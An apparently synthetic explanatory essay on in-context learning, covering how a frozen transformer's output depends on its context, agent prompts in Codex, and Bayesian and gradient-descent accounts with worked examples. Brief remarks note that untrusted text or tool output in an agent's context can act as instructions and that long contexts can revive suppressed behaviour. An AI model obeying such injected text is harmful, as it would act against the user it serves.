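# In-context learning as conditional prediction: how a context steers a model whose weights do not change

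## What the formula y = M(x | C; θ) says

A trained language model learns in context when it picks up a task from text placed before a question, without any change to its weights. For example, a user who wants to sort customer reviews into praise and complaint can type three labeled reviews and a fourth without a label, and the model will usually fill in the missing label. The same model can then translate a contract or continue a column of temperatures for someone else without being retrained.

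In the formula y = M(x | C; θ), M is the model and y is its output. The input x is the item someone wants an output for, here the fourth review. The context C is everything else the model reads, including instructions, worked examples, documents, results from tools, and earlier turns of a conversation. θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns text into predictions. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that drew wide attention to the subject in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Researchers call a model frozen when θ stays the same while x and C vary from one use to the next, as they do here.

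### From text to probabilities

Text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with an integer that marks its place in a fixed vocabulary. The model is trained to predict which token comes next. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that this training task is rudimentary and reveals little about how a model carries it out.

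One run of the network, from the tokens to a prediction, is a forward pass. Current language models are mostly transformers, and a widely used description of what happens inside one comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The network first swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum that the network keeps separately at each position in the text. Then the layers take their turns, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each computes something from the current sum and adds the result back in. With hₗ for the sum after layer l, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

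hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (MLP output)

Since layers only ever add, a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three short vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head compares its query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It converts the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one, which determine how much information comes from each position. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, applies a linear map to the mixture, and adds the result to the residual stream at the position being updated.

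C can therefore affect the prediction for x only through attention. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, and so no attention. At best, such a model learns which token tends to follow the current one ("Obama" after "Barack"), and earlier text has no effect on its prediction.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by replacing each score z with e to the power z and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, their log-odds, is therefore the difference between their scores.

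So the equals sign in the formula is shorthand. A forward pass delivers a whole distribution, and y is a draw from it:

y ∼ M(· | x, C; θ)

where the dot holds the place of every possible output. A program can sample from this distribution, or it can take the most probable of a set of candidate answers, which is how Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define the prediction. If the answer runs to several tokens, the program appends the first one to the sequence, runs the model again to get the second, and carries on like that; the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way. Talk of "the model's answer" tends to hide some of this. The same x, C and θ can yield different answers on different occasions. And a context may do a good deal of work without changing the top answer at all, say by raising its probability from 0.55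 to 0.95.

### One input, two contexts

A capable model given "big → small, up → down, hot →" outputs "cold". Given "big → grand, cat → chat, hot →", the same model outputs "chaud", French for "hot". The input x ("hot") and the weights θ are the same in both cases, so the difference in the output y comes entirely from the context C, the example pairs before "hot".

The model makes its prediction at the final arrow, which starts out as the same vector in both prompts, except perhaps for a marking of its position. The same is true of "hot". A transformer without layers would therefore make the same prediction for both prompts. In a real transformer, attention heads at "hot" and at the final arrow take in information from the earlier pairs, so the residual streams for the two prompts diverge over the layers and the final scores differ. Suppose "cold" scores 6 and "chaud" scores 2 after the pairs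 of opposites. The log-odds are then 4, and the odds for "cold" are about 55 to 1. If the French pairs lower "cold" to 3 and raise "chaud" to 7, the odds are about 55 to 1 for "chaud".

Either French pair alone could fit a rule other than translation. "Grand" is also an English word, close in meaning to "big", and "chat" is an English word that differs from "cat" by one letter. It takes both pairs to make French the obvious reading, which is roughly the intuition behind treating a context as evidence about an unstated task. Even together, the pairs do not fully determine the output. A hot curry is "épicé" rather than "chaud", and a feminine noun would call for "chaude". *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) allows for this in its definition, where the function behind the examples may be partly random.

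The bar between x and C marks a division made by the analyst, and nothing inside the network corresponds to it. The model receives one sequence, "big → small, up → down, hot →", and the analyst treats "hot" as the input and the rest as context. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) likewise joins examples and queries into a single sequence before a fixed transformer processes it. The analyst could also treat "up" as the input and ask how probable "down" was after a single example. Dong and colleagues describe a scoring method that instead measures how probable the input is, given the context and a candidate answer. Chat products mark where one speaker stops and another begins, but the marks are tokens in the same sequence. This leaves open whether they can keep untrusted text from acting as an instruction.

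While the model runs, the effect of C exists only as activations, the temporary numbers that a forward pass produces. Because no position can draw on later ones, the keys and values for "big → small, up → down" are the same whatever word follows. A server can compute them once, store them, and reuse them for "hot", "wet" and "early". Later positions can access the context only through these keys and values. Once the server discards them, the context has no further influence, because it never changed θ.

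Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare a model with fixed weights to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but forms no lasting new ones. They assign attention an infinite update rate and the MLP blocks, where they locate the model's long-term knowledge, a rate of zero. The weights inside the attention heads are also fixed, and only the stored keys and values change. The comparison applies to a model in use. A developer can train a later version on saved conversations, but that version has a different θ and so counts as a different model.

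### What fills C in current systems

In the "hot" example, C is half a line long. In current products, much of C is text that the user never typed. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, engineers building agents now have to manage things such as system instructions, tools, external data, message history and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

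Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists the contents of the prompt used by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The prompt opens with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and general instructions. It then gives rules on file permissions and network access, any instructions from the user's configuration file, instructions that Codex collects from several other places, and a note of the current folder and command shell. The user's request comes last, for example to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. It would be natural to call the request x and everything before it C.

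An agent of this kind is a model in a loop with an ordinary program, the harness, which carries out the actions that the model's output requests. In Bolin's example the model responds to the README request with some reasoning and a tool call, a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the printed file to the prompt, and queries the model again. This goes on until the model produces a message to the user instead of a tool call. If the user replies (Bolin's complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed), the message and the reply go on the end as well. Write Cₜ for the whole prompt at step t, request included, yₜ for the model's output and oₜ for whatever the tool returned. Then

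yₜ ∼ M(· | Cₜ; θ) and Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + yₜ + oₜ

where the plus signs mean joining text end to end. Everything here has a time index except θ. If an agent handles a code base better after an hour in it than at the start, the improvement has come through the growing text. The same loop means that the model's own output steers its later output, and so does anything a tool brings back, whoever wrote it.

Codex sends the full history with every request, but the server doesn't have to process it all again. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation. The match must be exact because changing an early token alters the keys and values of the tokens after it. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to prevent this reuse.

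Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together, and an agent may fill it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Once the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a step Bolin calls compaction. In an early version, the model wrote a summary to serve as the substitute; the newer substitute includes an encrypted item that users cannot read. Anything the substitute omits no longer affects the model unless a tool fetches it again.

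Stored "memory" also works by changing C. A program saves text outside the model, perhaps a note of the user's preferences, and adds it to C when a later conversation begins. Codex uses project files named AGENTS.md in the same way. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that these files hold information such as coding conventions and which tests to run. The model appears to the user to remember because C now includes the saved text. The weights θ do not change, and deleting the saved text removes the memory.

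### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than large language models. In the 2010s, researchers in meta-learning, or learning to learn, trained networks on many small tasks so that the networks could learn new ones quickly. In one branch of this work, a slow outer loop adjusted the weights across tasks, while a fast inner loop learned each task entirely in the network's activations. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) places the abilities of language models in that tradition.

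*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used the name "in-context learning" for the inner loop. The researchers trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token in a large amount of text, without deliberately constructing a series of tasks. They tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot result matched or beat the best systems that answered without looking anything up, including ones that had undergone fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widened as models grew. Even with examples, GPT-3 struggled on tests of whether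 one sentence follows from another.

Examples of other trivia questions rarely contain the fact needed to answer the next one, so most of the TriviaQA gain must have come from better use of information already stored in θ.

Brown and colleagues counted both instructions and examples as ways to specify a task. Later theory focused mostly on examples, which are pairs of an input and its answer. Lampinen and colleagues argue for a much broader view of in-context learning. They propose that some form of it will arise from training on sequences where the best possible predictor does better when it can see what came earlier than when it sees only the current item and its position. This view includes the use of instructions and explanations, the continuation of time series, and responses to role prompts. In one experiment they cite, a preface announcing a masterful French translator worked better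 than simple few-shot prompts. The view even includes working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the earlier words determine that "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaced "big", "it" would be the suitcase.

This wide definition makes nearly all language modelling a form of in-context learning, so it arguably no longer distinguishes anything. But the narrow one fits badly with a system like Codex, where instructions, files and tool results take up so much of the prompt. A workable compromise is to count any change in a frozen model's predictions that suits the task its context shows or describes. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark, reserves "in-context learning" for patterns picked up from examples and uses "context learning" where the context supplies new knowledge that the model then has to reason with. The two place different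 demands on the model, though both have the form M(x | C; θ).

The notation varies between papers. Dong and colleagues write M(yⱼ | C, x) for the probability of a candidate answer yⱼ. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) puts the parameters in a subscript, P_θ(y | C, x), and *Credit Network Modeling and Analysis via Large Language Models* (2025) combines context and question into one prompt z and writes M(y | z). These differ only in notation. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) write f(x; θ(c)), which looks different in kind because the context c determines a set of adapted parameters, and those parameters make the prediction. Taken literally, this is false of a frozen transformer, whose stored weights never change. But they prove that in a restricted setting (squared-error loss, a linear final step, fixed features) adapting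 the parameters explicitly and adapting the computation implicitly are the same statistical method, so someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which had happened.

### What the formula leaves open

That equivalence is a good reason not to infer a mechanism from the notation. The formula rules out any explanation in which the weights change during use, or in which a context keeps its influence after the model has lost all access to it. Otherwise it specifies only that the output depends on C, not how. Any rule for getting from C and x to a distribution can be written with the same vertical bar, so the bar's resemblance to the one in conditional probability doesn't show that the model weighs evidence.

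The Gradient's overview *In-Context Learning, In Context* describes several quite different rules that researchers have proposed for how the model uses its context. On one account, the context helps the model locate a concept it acquired in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. On another, the forward pass carries out something like gradient descent, the stepwise error correction used in training, with the examples as its data. Work on the internals of small transformers points to attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. All of these are compatible with the formula and with a model that answers "cold" after one context and "chaud" after the other. In a footnote to the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues explain that their terms are meant to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises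 a pattern it saw in training.

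## The view that context is evidence about the task

The Bayesian account explains the switch from "cold" to "chaud" as a shift in the probabilities of different tasks. Written text comes from many kinds of source, and a vocabulary exercise on opposites continues differently from a bilingual glossary. To predict such text well, a model must estimate from the words so far which kind of text it is. On this account, a user who types example pairs relies on the same estimate.

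On this view, a context helps the model locate a concept it learned in pretraining. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes a concept as a bundle of statistics about a type of document, such as its topics, its format and how one item relates to the next. Any part of the prompt can help the model locate the concept, including the choice of inputs, the range of answers, the layout and the pairing of inputs with answers.

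As a formula, the prediction is

p(y | x, C) = Σ p(y | x, task) p(task | C)

where the sum runs over latent tasks, the unstated rules or sources that might have produced the context. Each task comes with its own prediction for x. The formula averages these predictions and gives more weight to the tasks that the context supports. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution. It assumes that the examples matter only for what they reveal about the task, so that someone who already knew the task could ignore them.

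The weights come from Bayes' rule,

p(task | C) ∝ p(C | task) p(task)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, p(task), is the probability of a task before any context. The likelihood, p(C | task), measures how well the task predicts the context, and the posterior, p(task | C), is the probability of the task once the context is in.

### Two tasks in numbers

Suppose a list like "big → grand, cat → chat, hot →" has only two possible tasks, antonyms with a prior of 0.9 and translation into French with a prior of 0.1. A glossary might well give "grand" for "big", say with probability 0.4. A list of antonyms would do so only through a slip or a very odd choice, say with probability 0.02. The pair "big → grand" is then 20 times as likely under translation. Multiplying each prior by its relative likelihood gives 0.1 × 20 = 2 for translation and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for antonyms, so the posterior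 for translation is 2 / 2.9, or about 0.69. If "cat → chat" is also 20 times as likely under translation, the values become 40 and 0.9, and the posterior rises to about 0.98.

To turn the probabilities of tasks into probabilities of words, suppose that "chaud" has probability 0.9 if the task is translation, which leaves some probability for "épicé", and that "cold" has probability 0.9 if the task is giving antonyms.

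| French pairs in the context | Translation | "chaud" | "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.001 |

After one pair, both tasks are still plausible under the formula. A program that always takes the most probable answer would output "chaud", but one that samples would output "cold" more than a quarter of the time.

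The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of translation start at log(0.1 / 0.9), about −2.2, and each pair adds log 20, about 3.0, giving 0.8, 3.8 and 6.8 after one, two and three pairs. Independent examples add equal amounts on this scale, however close the probability already is to 0 or 1.

### A prior learned from documents

A language model's training text has no task labels, so the account has to explain where the prior comes from. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that it comes from the coherence of ordinary documents. Short biographies, for instance, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that recognizes this pattern partway through a document predicts the rest better. It can then use the same ability on a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi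 was Indian", "Marie Curie was", for which GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability.

This prompt doesn't look like any real biography, which would go on from "German" to Einstein's work and would be unlikely to jump to Gandhi. The prompt therefore comes from a different distribution than the training text. Textbook results about Bayesian learning usually assume that the two distributions match, so they don't apply here. Xie and colleagues set out to prove that the inference can succeed despite this mismatch.

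"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" models documents with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states at random, according to a table of transition probabilities, and produces a token at each state. Each concept is one such table. To generate a document, the process picks a concept at random and then generates every token from it. To generate a prompt, it picks one concept, generates several short examples from it independently, and joins them with a delimiter such as a line break.

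The proof compares each rival concept with the true one. After n examples, the rival's weight relative to the true concept is exp(n · r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks to zero and only the true concept is left in the sum. The tokens inside an example lower r because the true concept predicts them better on average. The unnatural joins can raise r, but each by only a bounded amount. For the guarantee to hold, the evidence inside an example, summed over its tokens, must exceed the worst-case error from the example's start and delimiter. In the "hot" example, each pair contributes about 3 in log-odds, so the guarantee would fail if a join could shift the log-odds by more than 3 in the wrong direction.

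Under this condition, Xie and colleagues proved that the most probable output converges to the best possible answer as the number of examples grows. When a rival concept is too similar to the true one to satisfy the condition, its predictions are similar too, so confusing the two adds only limited error, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of an example. The theorem assumes that the true concept is in the training mixture and that the model fits its training distribution perfectly. It therefore describes the training distribution, and applies to a real network only as far as the network fits that distribution.

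To test whether real networks do this, the researchers built a small synthetic dataset called GINC. Each hidden state pairs an entity with a property, such as Einstein with nationality, and the pair determines the token. Entities change slowly, while the concept governs how properties follow one another. The researchers used five concepts to generate 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network without attention) on them, then tested the networks on prompts with up to 64 examples.

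Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. With the smallest vocabulary, 64 examples and ten tokens per example, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 16-layer one 85% and an LSTM 96%. Because the LSTM did best despite having no attention, the structure of the data seems to matter more here than the architecture. Changes to the training data also support this, since in-context learning failed when the documents came from a single concept or contained every possible transition in random order. It also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training mixture.

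Some of the failures also fit the theory. In one variant of GINC, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added, as expected if the joins between examples do harm until the evidence outweighs them. The theory fits the effect of model size less well. Xie and colleagues report that a 16-layer model was more accurate than a 12-layer one at the same training loss, which a theory about the text alone can't explain. This effect is not very secure, though, because the error ranges overlap at the smallest vocabulary and the two models perform equally well at the largest.

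### Why training on prediction leads towards Bayes' rule

The result may depend on GINC's particular structure. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) sets out step by step a more general argument that does not require hidden Markov models.

At each step of the outer loop of meta-learning, the program clears the network's memory, draws a task at random, generates a sequence from that task, and adjusts the weights to make the sequence more probable. The network receives the sequence but never the identity of the task. The error measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the sequence, which is also standard in pretraining language models.

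Averaging over tasks gives the overall probability of each sequence:

ξ(sequence) = Σ p(sequence | task) p(task)

No predictor that isn't told the task can have a lower average log loss than ξ. A network π's average log loss exceeds that of ξ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is the average of log ξ − log π. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and ξ agree. Training that lowers the network's log loss therefore moves it towards ξ.

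By the rules of probability, ξ's prediction for the next token after a context is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by each task's posterior probability. This is the posterior predictive formula again. A network that reaches the minimum log loss must match this formula at every position, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

In the two-task example, a fraction 0.69 of the sequences come from translation after "big → grand". Suppose the network had to predict only which kind of sequence it was. A forecast of 0.9 for translation would give an average loss of 0.79, a forecast of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.69, and the correct forecast of 0.69 would give 0.62, the lowest possible. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the loss, so training discourages both. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the outcome "amortized" inference because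 most of the computation happens in pretraining, and the trained model reuses the result without running Bayes' rule over an explicit prior.

The argument assumes that the network has enough capacity to represent the Bayesian predictor, that training converges fully, and that the inputs in use resemble those in training. Genewein and colleagues note that large language models may violate each of these assumptions. Pretraining also has no explicit step that draws tasks, so they treat it as an implicit version of the loop, over an unknown mixture of sources. They still expect better models to come closer to the Bayesian ideal. That seems right for pretraining, but post-training complicates it, because rewarding responses that people or graders prefer is a different objective from predicting text.

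Small transformers can come close to exact Bayesian prediction under favourable conditions. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained transformers with under three million parameters on tasks whose exact posterior they could calculate. In one task, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such matchings and the training set held 100,000, so memorising them would not have helped. At each step, the transformer's uncertainty matched the exact value to within about a thousandth of a bit, while the errors of networks without attention or memory were orders of magnitude larger.

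Such a match is evidence of what the network computes, but much weaker evidence of how. In the matching task, the ideal prediction spreads probability evenly over the outputs that have not yet appeared. A network that learned to exclude used outputs would do as well as one that kept track of every remaining matching. Agarwal and colleagues also used a harder task, in which each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model and the network must update its estimate at every step. The network's predictions were equally close to the ideal there, and a shortcut is harder to imagine. Other researchers have used a test based on martingales to study the separate question of whether large pretrained models are as consistent.

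### From the ideal predictor to error bounds

The meta-training argument describes a limit that no real network reaches. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, turned the same picture into bounds for finite training and short prompts. They start by splitting the average squared error of a model's in-context predictions into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

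The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one, and better training can reduce it. The posterior variance is the error that even the ideal predictor makes, because the context leaves the task uncertain. Pretraining cannot remove this error, but more examples in the context reduce it.

For the Bayes gap, suppose that a developer trains on N prompts of L examples each, and that the model summarises the examples with m learned features. Up to constants and logarithms, the gap is then at most

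m^(−2α/d) + m/(LN) + 1/N

where d is the dimension of one example and α measures how smooth the ideal predictor is. More features make for a closer approximation (the left-hand term) but also take more data to learn (the middle one). The term 1/N does not depend on L. Each prompt contains only one task, so longer prompts can't make up for too few tasks.

When tasks come from a mixture of families, such as straight-line and curved relationships, the posterior variance after k examples is at most the difficulty of the right family plus a penalty for uncertainty about which family is right. This penalty depends on the prior odds against the right family, which are 9 to 1 for translation in the "hot" example, and it falls exponentially with k. A few examples therefore largely settle which family the task belongs to, and most of the remaining error comes from details within that family, such as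 the slope of a line.

Wakayama and Suzuki checked this on a GPT-2-style transformer trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression problems. A curve using both N and L explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap, while curves using only one explained 3% or less. After a few examples, the model's error was close to that of an ideal predictor that was given the family from the start.

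The bound on the Bayes gap applies to a simplified transformer whose attention gives every example equal weight. This model omits the comparison of queries and keys that real attention depends on, and it suits examples whose order doesn't matter better than documents or conversations. The split into two parts holds for any model, and the exponential fall in the penalty is a property of the ideal predictor. Since these are upper bounds with unspecified constants, they give the shape of the error curve, but a user can't calculate from them how many examples a commercial model will need.

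### Instructions as evidence

Most prompts describe a task more than they demonstrate it. The account also covers descriptions, because "translate into French" is strong evidence for one task over another. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats a description as a prior and measures its value as the number of examples that would reduce the error by the same amount.

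Consider linear regression in five dimensions, where a task is a list of five coefficients and a description gives approximate values for them. A very specific description that is certain to concern the right task is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that it concerns some other task, it is worth only 4.7 examples, and making it more specific barely helps, because without examples even an ideal predictor can't tell whether the description applies. When the predictor has 100 examples to check it against, the same doubtful description is worth about 84 more. It therefore makes sense to add a few examples to any prompt instruction that might be out of date or meant for a different job.

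Transformers trained on this problem came close to the ideal. However, networks trained on data where 10% of descriptions were irrelevant still discounted descriptions by about that much when every test description was sound, so they got only 60% of the available value. With no examples to go on, they treated descriptions as being as reliable as those in their training data, as a Bayesian predictor with a fixed prior would.

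Results for pretrained language models were more mixed. Nguyen and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate an unknown average from a few numbers and a sentence stating a prior for it. The sentence with the most precise prior gave an ideal predictor as much information as about 35 examples. With reasoning off, every model they tested gained less than a third of that from the sentence, but with reasoning on, four of the six predicted almost exactly as the ideal predictor would.

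Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar divide. They gave models invented protein classes, explicit probabilities and a series of experimental results, then compared the models' stated posteriors with the exact ones. Without reasoning, the models' answers drifted far from Bayes' rule after a few experiments, but current open-weight models that used reasoning were nearly exact on problems that have a formula for the answer.

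A model that reasons writes out a calculation, and each step joins the context for the next, so its success shows that it can apply Bayes' rule as a procedure. The account concerns the implicit weighting of familiar tasks within a forward pass. Failure without reasoning is evidence against the idea that one forward pass can do Bayesian inference on any problem put into words. It is weaker evidence against the account itself, because combining a stated standard deviation with a handful of numbers would have helped a model predict few of its pretraining documents.

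### What the account predicts

If the account is right, models should adapt quickly to familiar tasks, and the ideal predictor does so in an exact sense. The mixture ξ always includes the right task's predictions with a weight of at least that task's prior, so its total log loss over a sequence of any length can exceed that of a predictor that knew the task by at most log(1 / prior). This limit is 2.3 for a task with a prior of 0.1 and 13.8 for a task with a prior of one in a million. About four examples as informative as "big → grand" would make up the difference of 11.5. This would explain how a handful of examples can pick out one task from an enormous number.

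By the same calculation, performance depends on the pretraining mix. If translation had a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.1, two French pairs would raise it only to 0.29, and a third would raise it to 0.89. The Stanford AI Lab cites a study by Razeghi and colleagues that is consistent with this. In the study, GPT-J, an open model, was more accurate on arithmetic problems whose numbers appeared more often in its training text. Such a correlation could also arise because a model handles common numbers better in general, regardless of what it infers about the task.

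Experiments that control the mix of tasks in the training data are more informative. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, into ordinary pretraining text at chosen frequencies. Wider models learned tasks that were too rare for narrower ones to learn. So a model's effective prior over tasks depends on its size as well as on how often each task appears in its data. A small model may give almost no weight to a rare task that a large model has learned from the same text.

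No single mix of training tasks is best. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compared training distributions with more and fewer extreme tasks. More extreme tasks made it easier for the model to identify the right task when conditions changed after training, but made it generalise worse when training data was limited, because much of the data covered unusual cases.

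A model cannot infer a task whose prior is exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior is also zero. The failure on new concepts in GINC is consistent with this, and Genewein and colleagues derive limits on prompting from it. How much this matters for large models depends on what counts as one task. Xie and colleagues suggest that a concept may have separable parts, such as syntax and meaning, so a model could handle a new combination of familiar parts. As *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out, people increasingly give agents long assignments that may never have occurred as complete tasks in pretraining, which makes the usual assumption of a positive prior harder to justify.

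Finally, further examples should bring diminishing returns. In the "hot" example, the first French pair raises the probability of "chaud" by 0.53, the next by 0.26 and the one after that by 0.02. Learning the details of a task is slower, but it also has diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues train networks on coins whose bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the ideal predictor, the expected squared error in the estimated bias after n flips is 1 / (6(n + 2)). Ten flips reduce it from 0.083 to 0.014, and ten more only to 0.008. Researchers have built on curves of this kind to develop scaling laws that treat each example as a Bayesian update, and have used these laws to study how suppressed behaviour returns in long contexts.

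Almost any sensible learning method has diminishing returns, so a flattening curve is weak evidence for this account over its competitors. The account also makes a more specific prediction, that an example should help only if it carries new information. Xie and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a passage-completion test. Five short examples gave an accuracy of 69.8%. Repeating those five doubled the length of the prompt but left accuracy almost unchanged at 69.6%, while adding five new examples raised it to 71.4%. Replacing the original five with longer ones raised accuracy to 70.7%, even though the test passages were short.

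## The view that the model learns from its context as if from training data

The Bayesian account specifies which prediction suits a context, but not the steps by which a network could reach it. Another account describes those steps by treating the examples in C as a small training set and the forward pass as a training run on that set. This run trains a second, much smaller model that exists only in the activations, so θ stays fixed.

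Most versions of this account propose gradient descent as the learning method. Gradient descent starts from some weights and measures the error on the examples. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight a short way in the direction that reduces the error. A number called the step size controls how far the weights move.

### Linear regression as a test case

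It is hard to say what a learning procedure would predict from word pairs such as "big → grand", so researchers turned to linear regression, where statisticians know the best possible answer. The hidden rule in these problems multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch only on such problems. For each training prompt, they drew a random rule with 20 weights, applied it to random inputs, and had the network predict each output from the pairs before it.

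Twenty examples determine 20 weights exactly, so least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error, then makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero scores about 1. Memorization can't explain errors this low. The transformer saw 32 million rules in training, and the best match among them for a new rule would give an error of about 0.2. A transformer trained on only 10,000 rules did similarly well, although the best match among those would give an error of about 0.5, so both transformers had learned a method for finding the rule.

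Low error doesn't show which algorithm a transformer uses, because several algorithms can solve the same problem. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, looked at cases where the algorithms disagree, such as prompts with fewer examples than the linear rule has weights. Many rules then fit the examples perfectly. Even in these cases, a 16-layer transformer closely matched the least-squares solution with the smallest weights. Networks of two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. Only one-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, and they did not match it well.

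The researchers also trained probes, small networks that recover a given quantity from another network's activations. A least-squares calculation first sums each input times its output, then computes the fitted weights. The probes recovered these quantities in the same order, the sum from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12. They did much worse on a control network that had learned one fixed rule and so had nothing to infer from its context. This is the most direct evidence here that the activations contain a fitted model, though it comes from small networks that the researchers trained only on regression.

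These results are compatible with the Bayesian account. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, ridge regression gives exactly the Bayesian average when the weights and the noise follow bell curves, and gradient descent approximates that average step by step. Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the examples and found that the transformer's predictions tracked the ridge penalty given by Bayes' rule, which is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights. In this setting, the learning procedure is one way to compute the answer that Bayes' rule gives.

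### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights that make a single attention layer carry out one step of gradient descent. The one change to standard attention is that the layer has no softmax, so it uses the raw scores between query and keys instead of converting them into proportions.

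Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit the rule "multiply by 2", and a small model that predicts w · x. Start with w = 0 and a step size of 0.1. The update is

w ← w + 0.1 × Σ (y − w · x) x

where the sum runs over the examples. With w = 0 the errors are simply the outputs, so the sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, and w becomes 1. For the input x = 3, the small model now predicts 3. The true answer is 6.

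An attention layer can get the same 3 without computing w. The query is 3, the keys are the example inputs 1 and 2, and the values are the example outputs 2 and 4. The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. Weighting the values by the scores gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and scaling by 0.1 gives 3. The results match because both methods multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent multiplies the example outputs by their inputs first and uses the new input last, while attention starts by multiplying the new input by the example inputs. Softmax would break this match because the values would no longer be multiplied by the raw scores.

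The network needs a second layer to take a second step. Von Oswald and colleagues' layer makes this possible by updating the examples as well as the query. It subtracts the small model's prediction from each example's output, so the next layer works on the remaining error. The query's output starts at 0 and accumulates the negative of the prediction, so the network's final step reverses the sign.

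| | Output stored for x = 1 | Output stored for x = 2 | Implied w | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

Here, each layer halves the remaining error. The network holds only the shrinking errors and the growing prediction, not the weight w.

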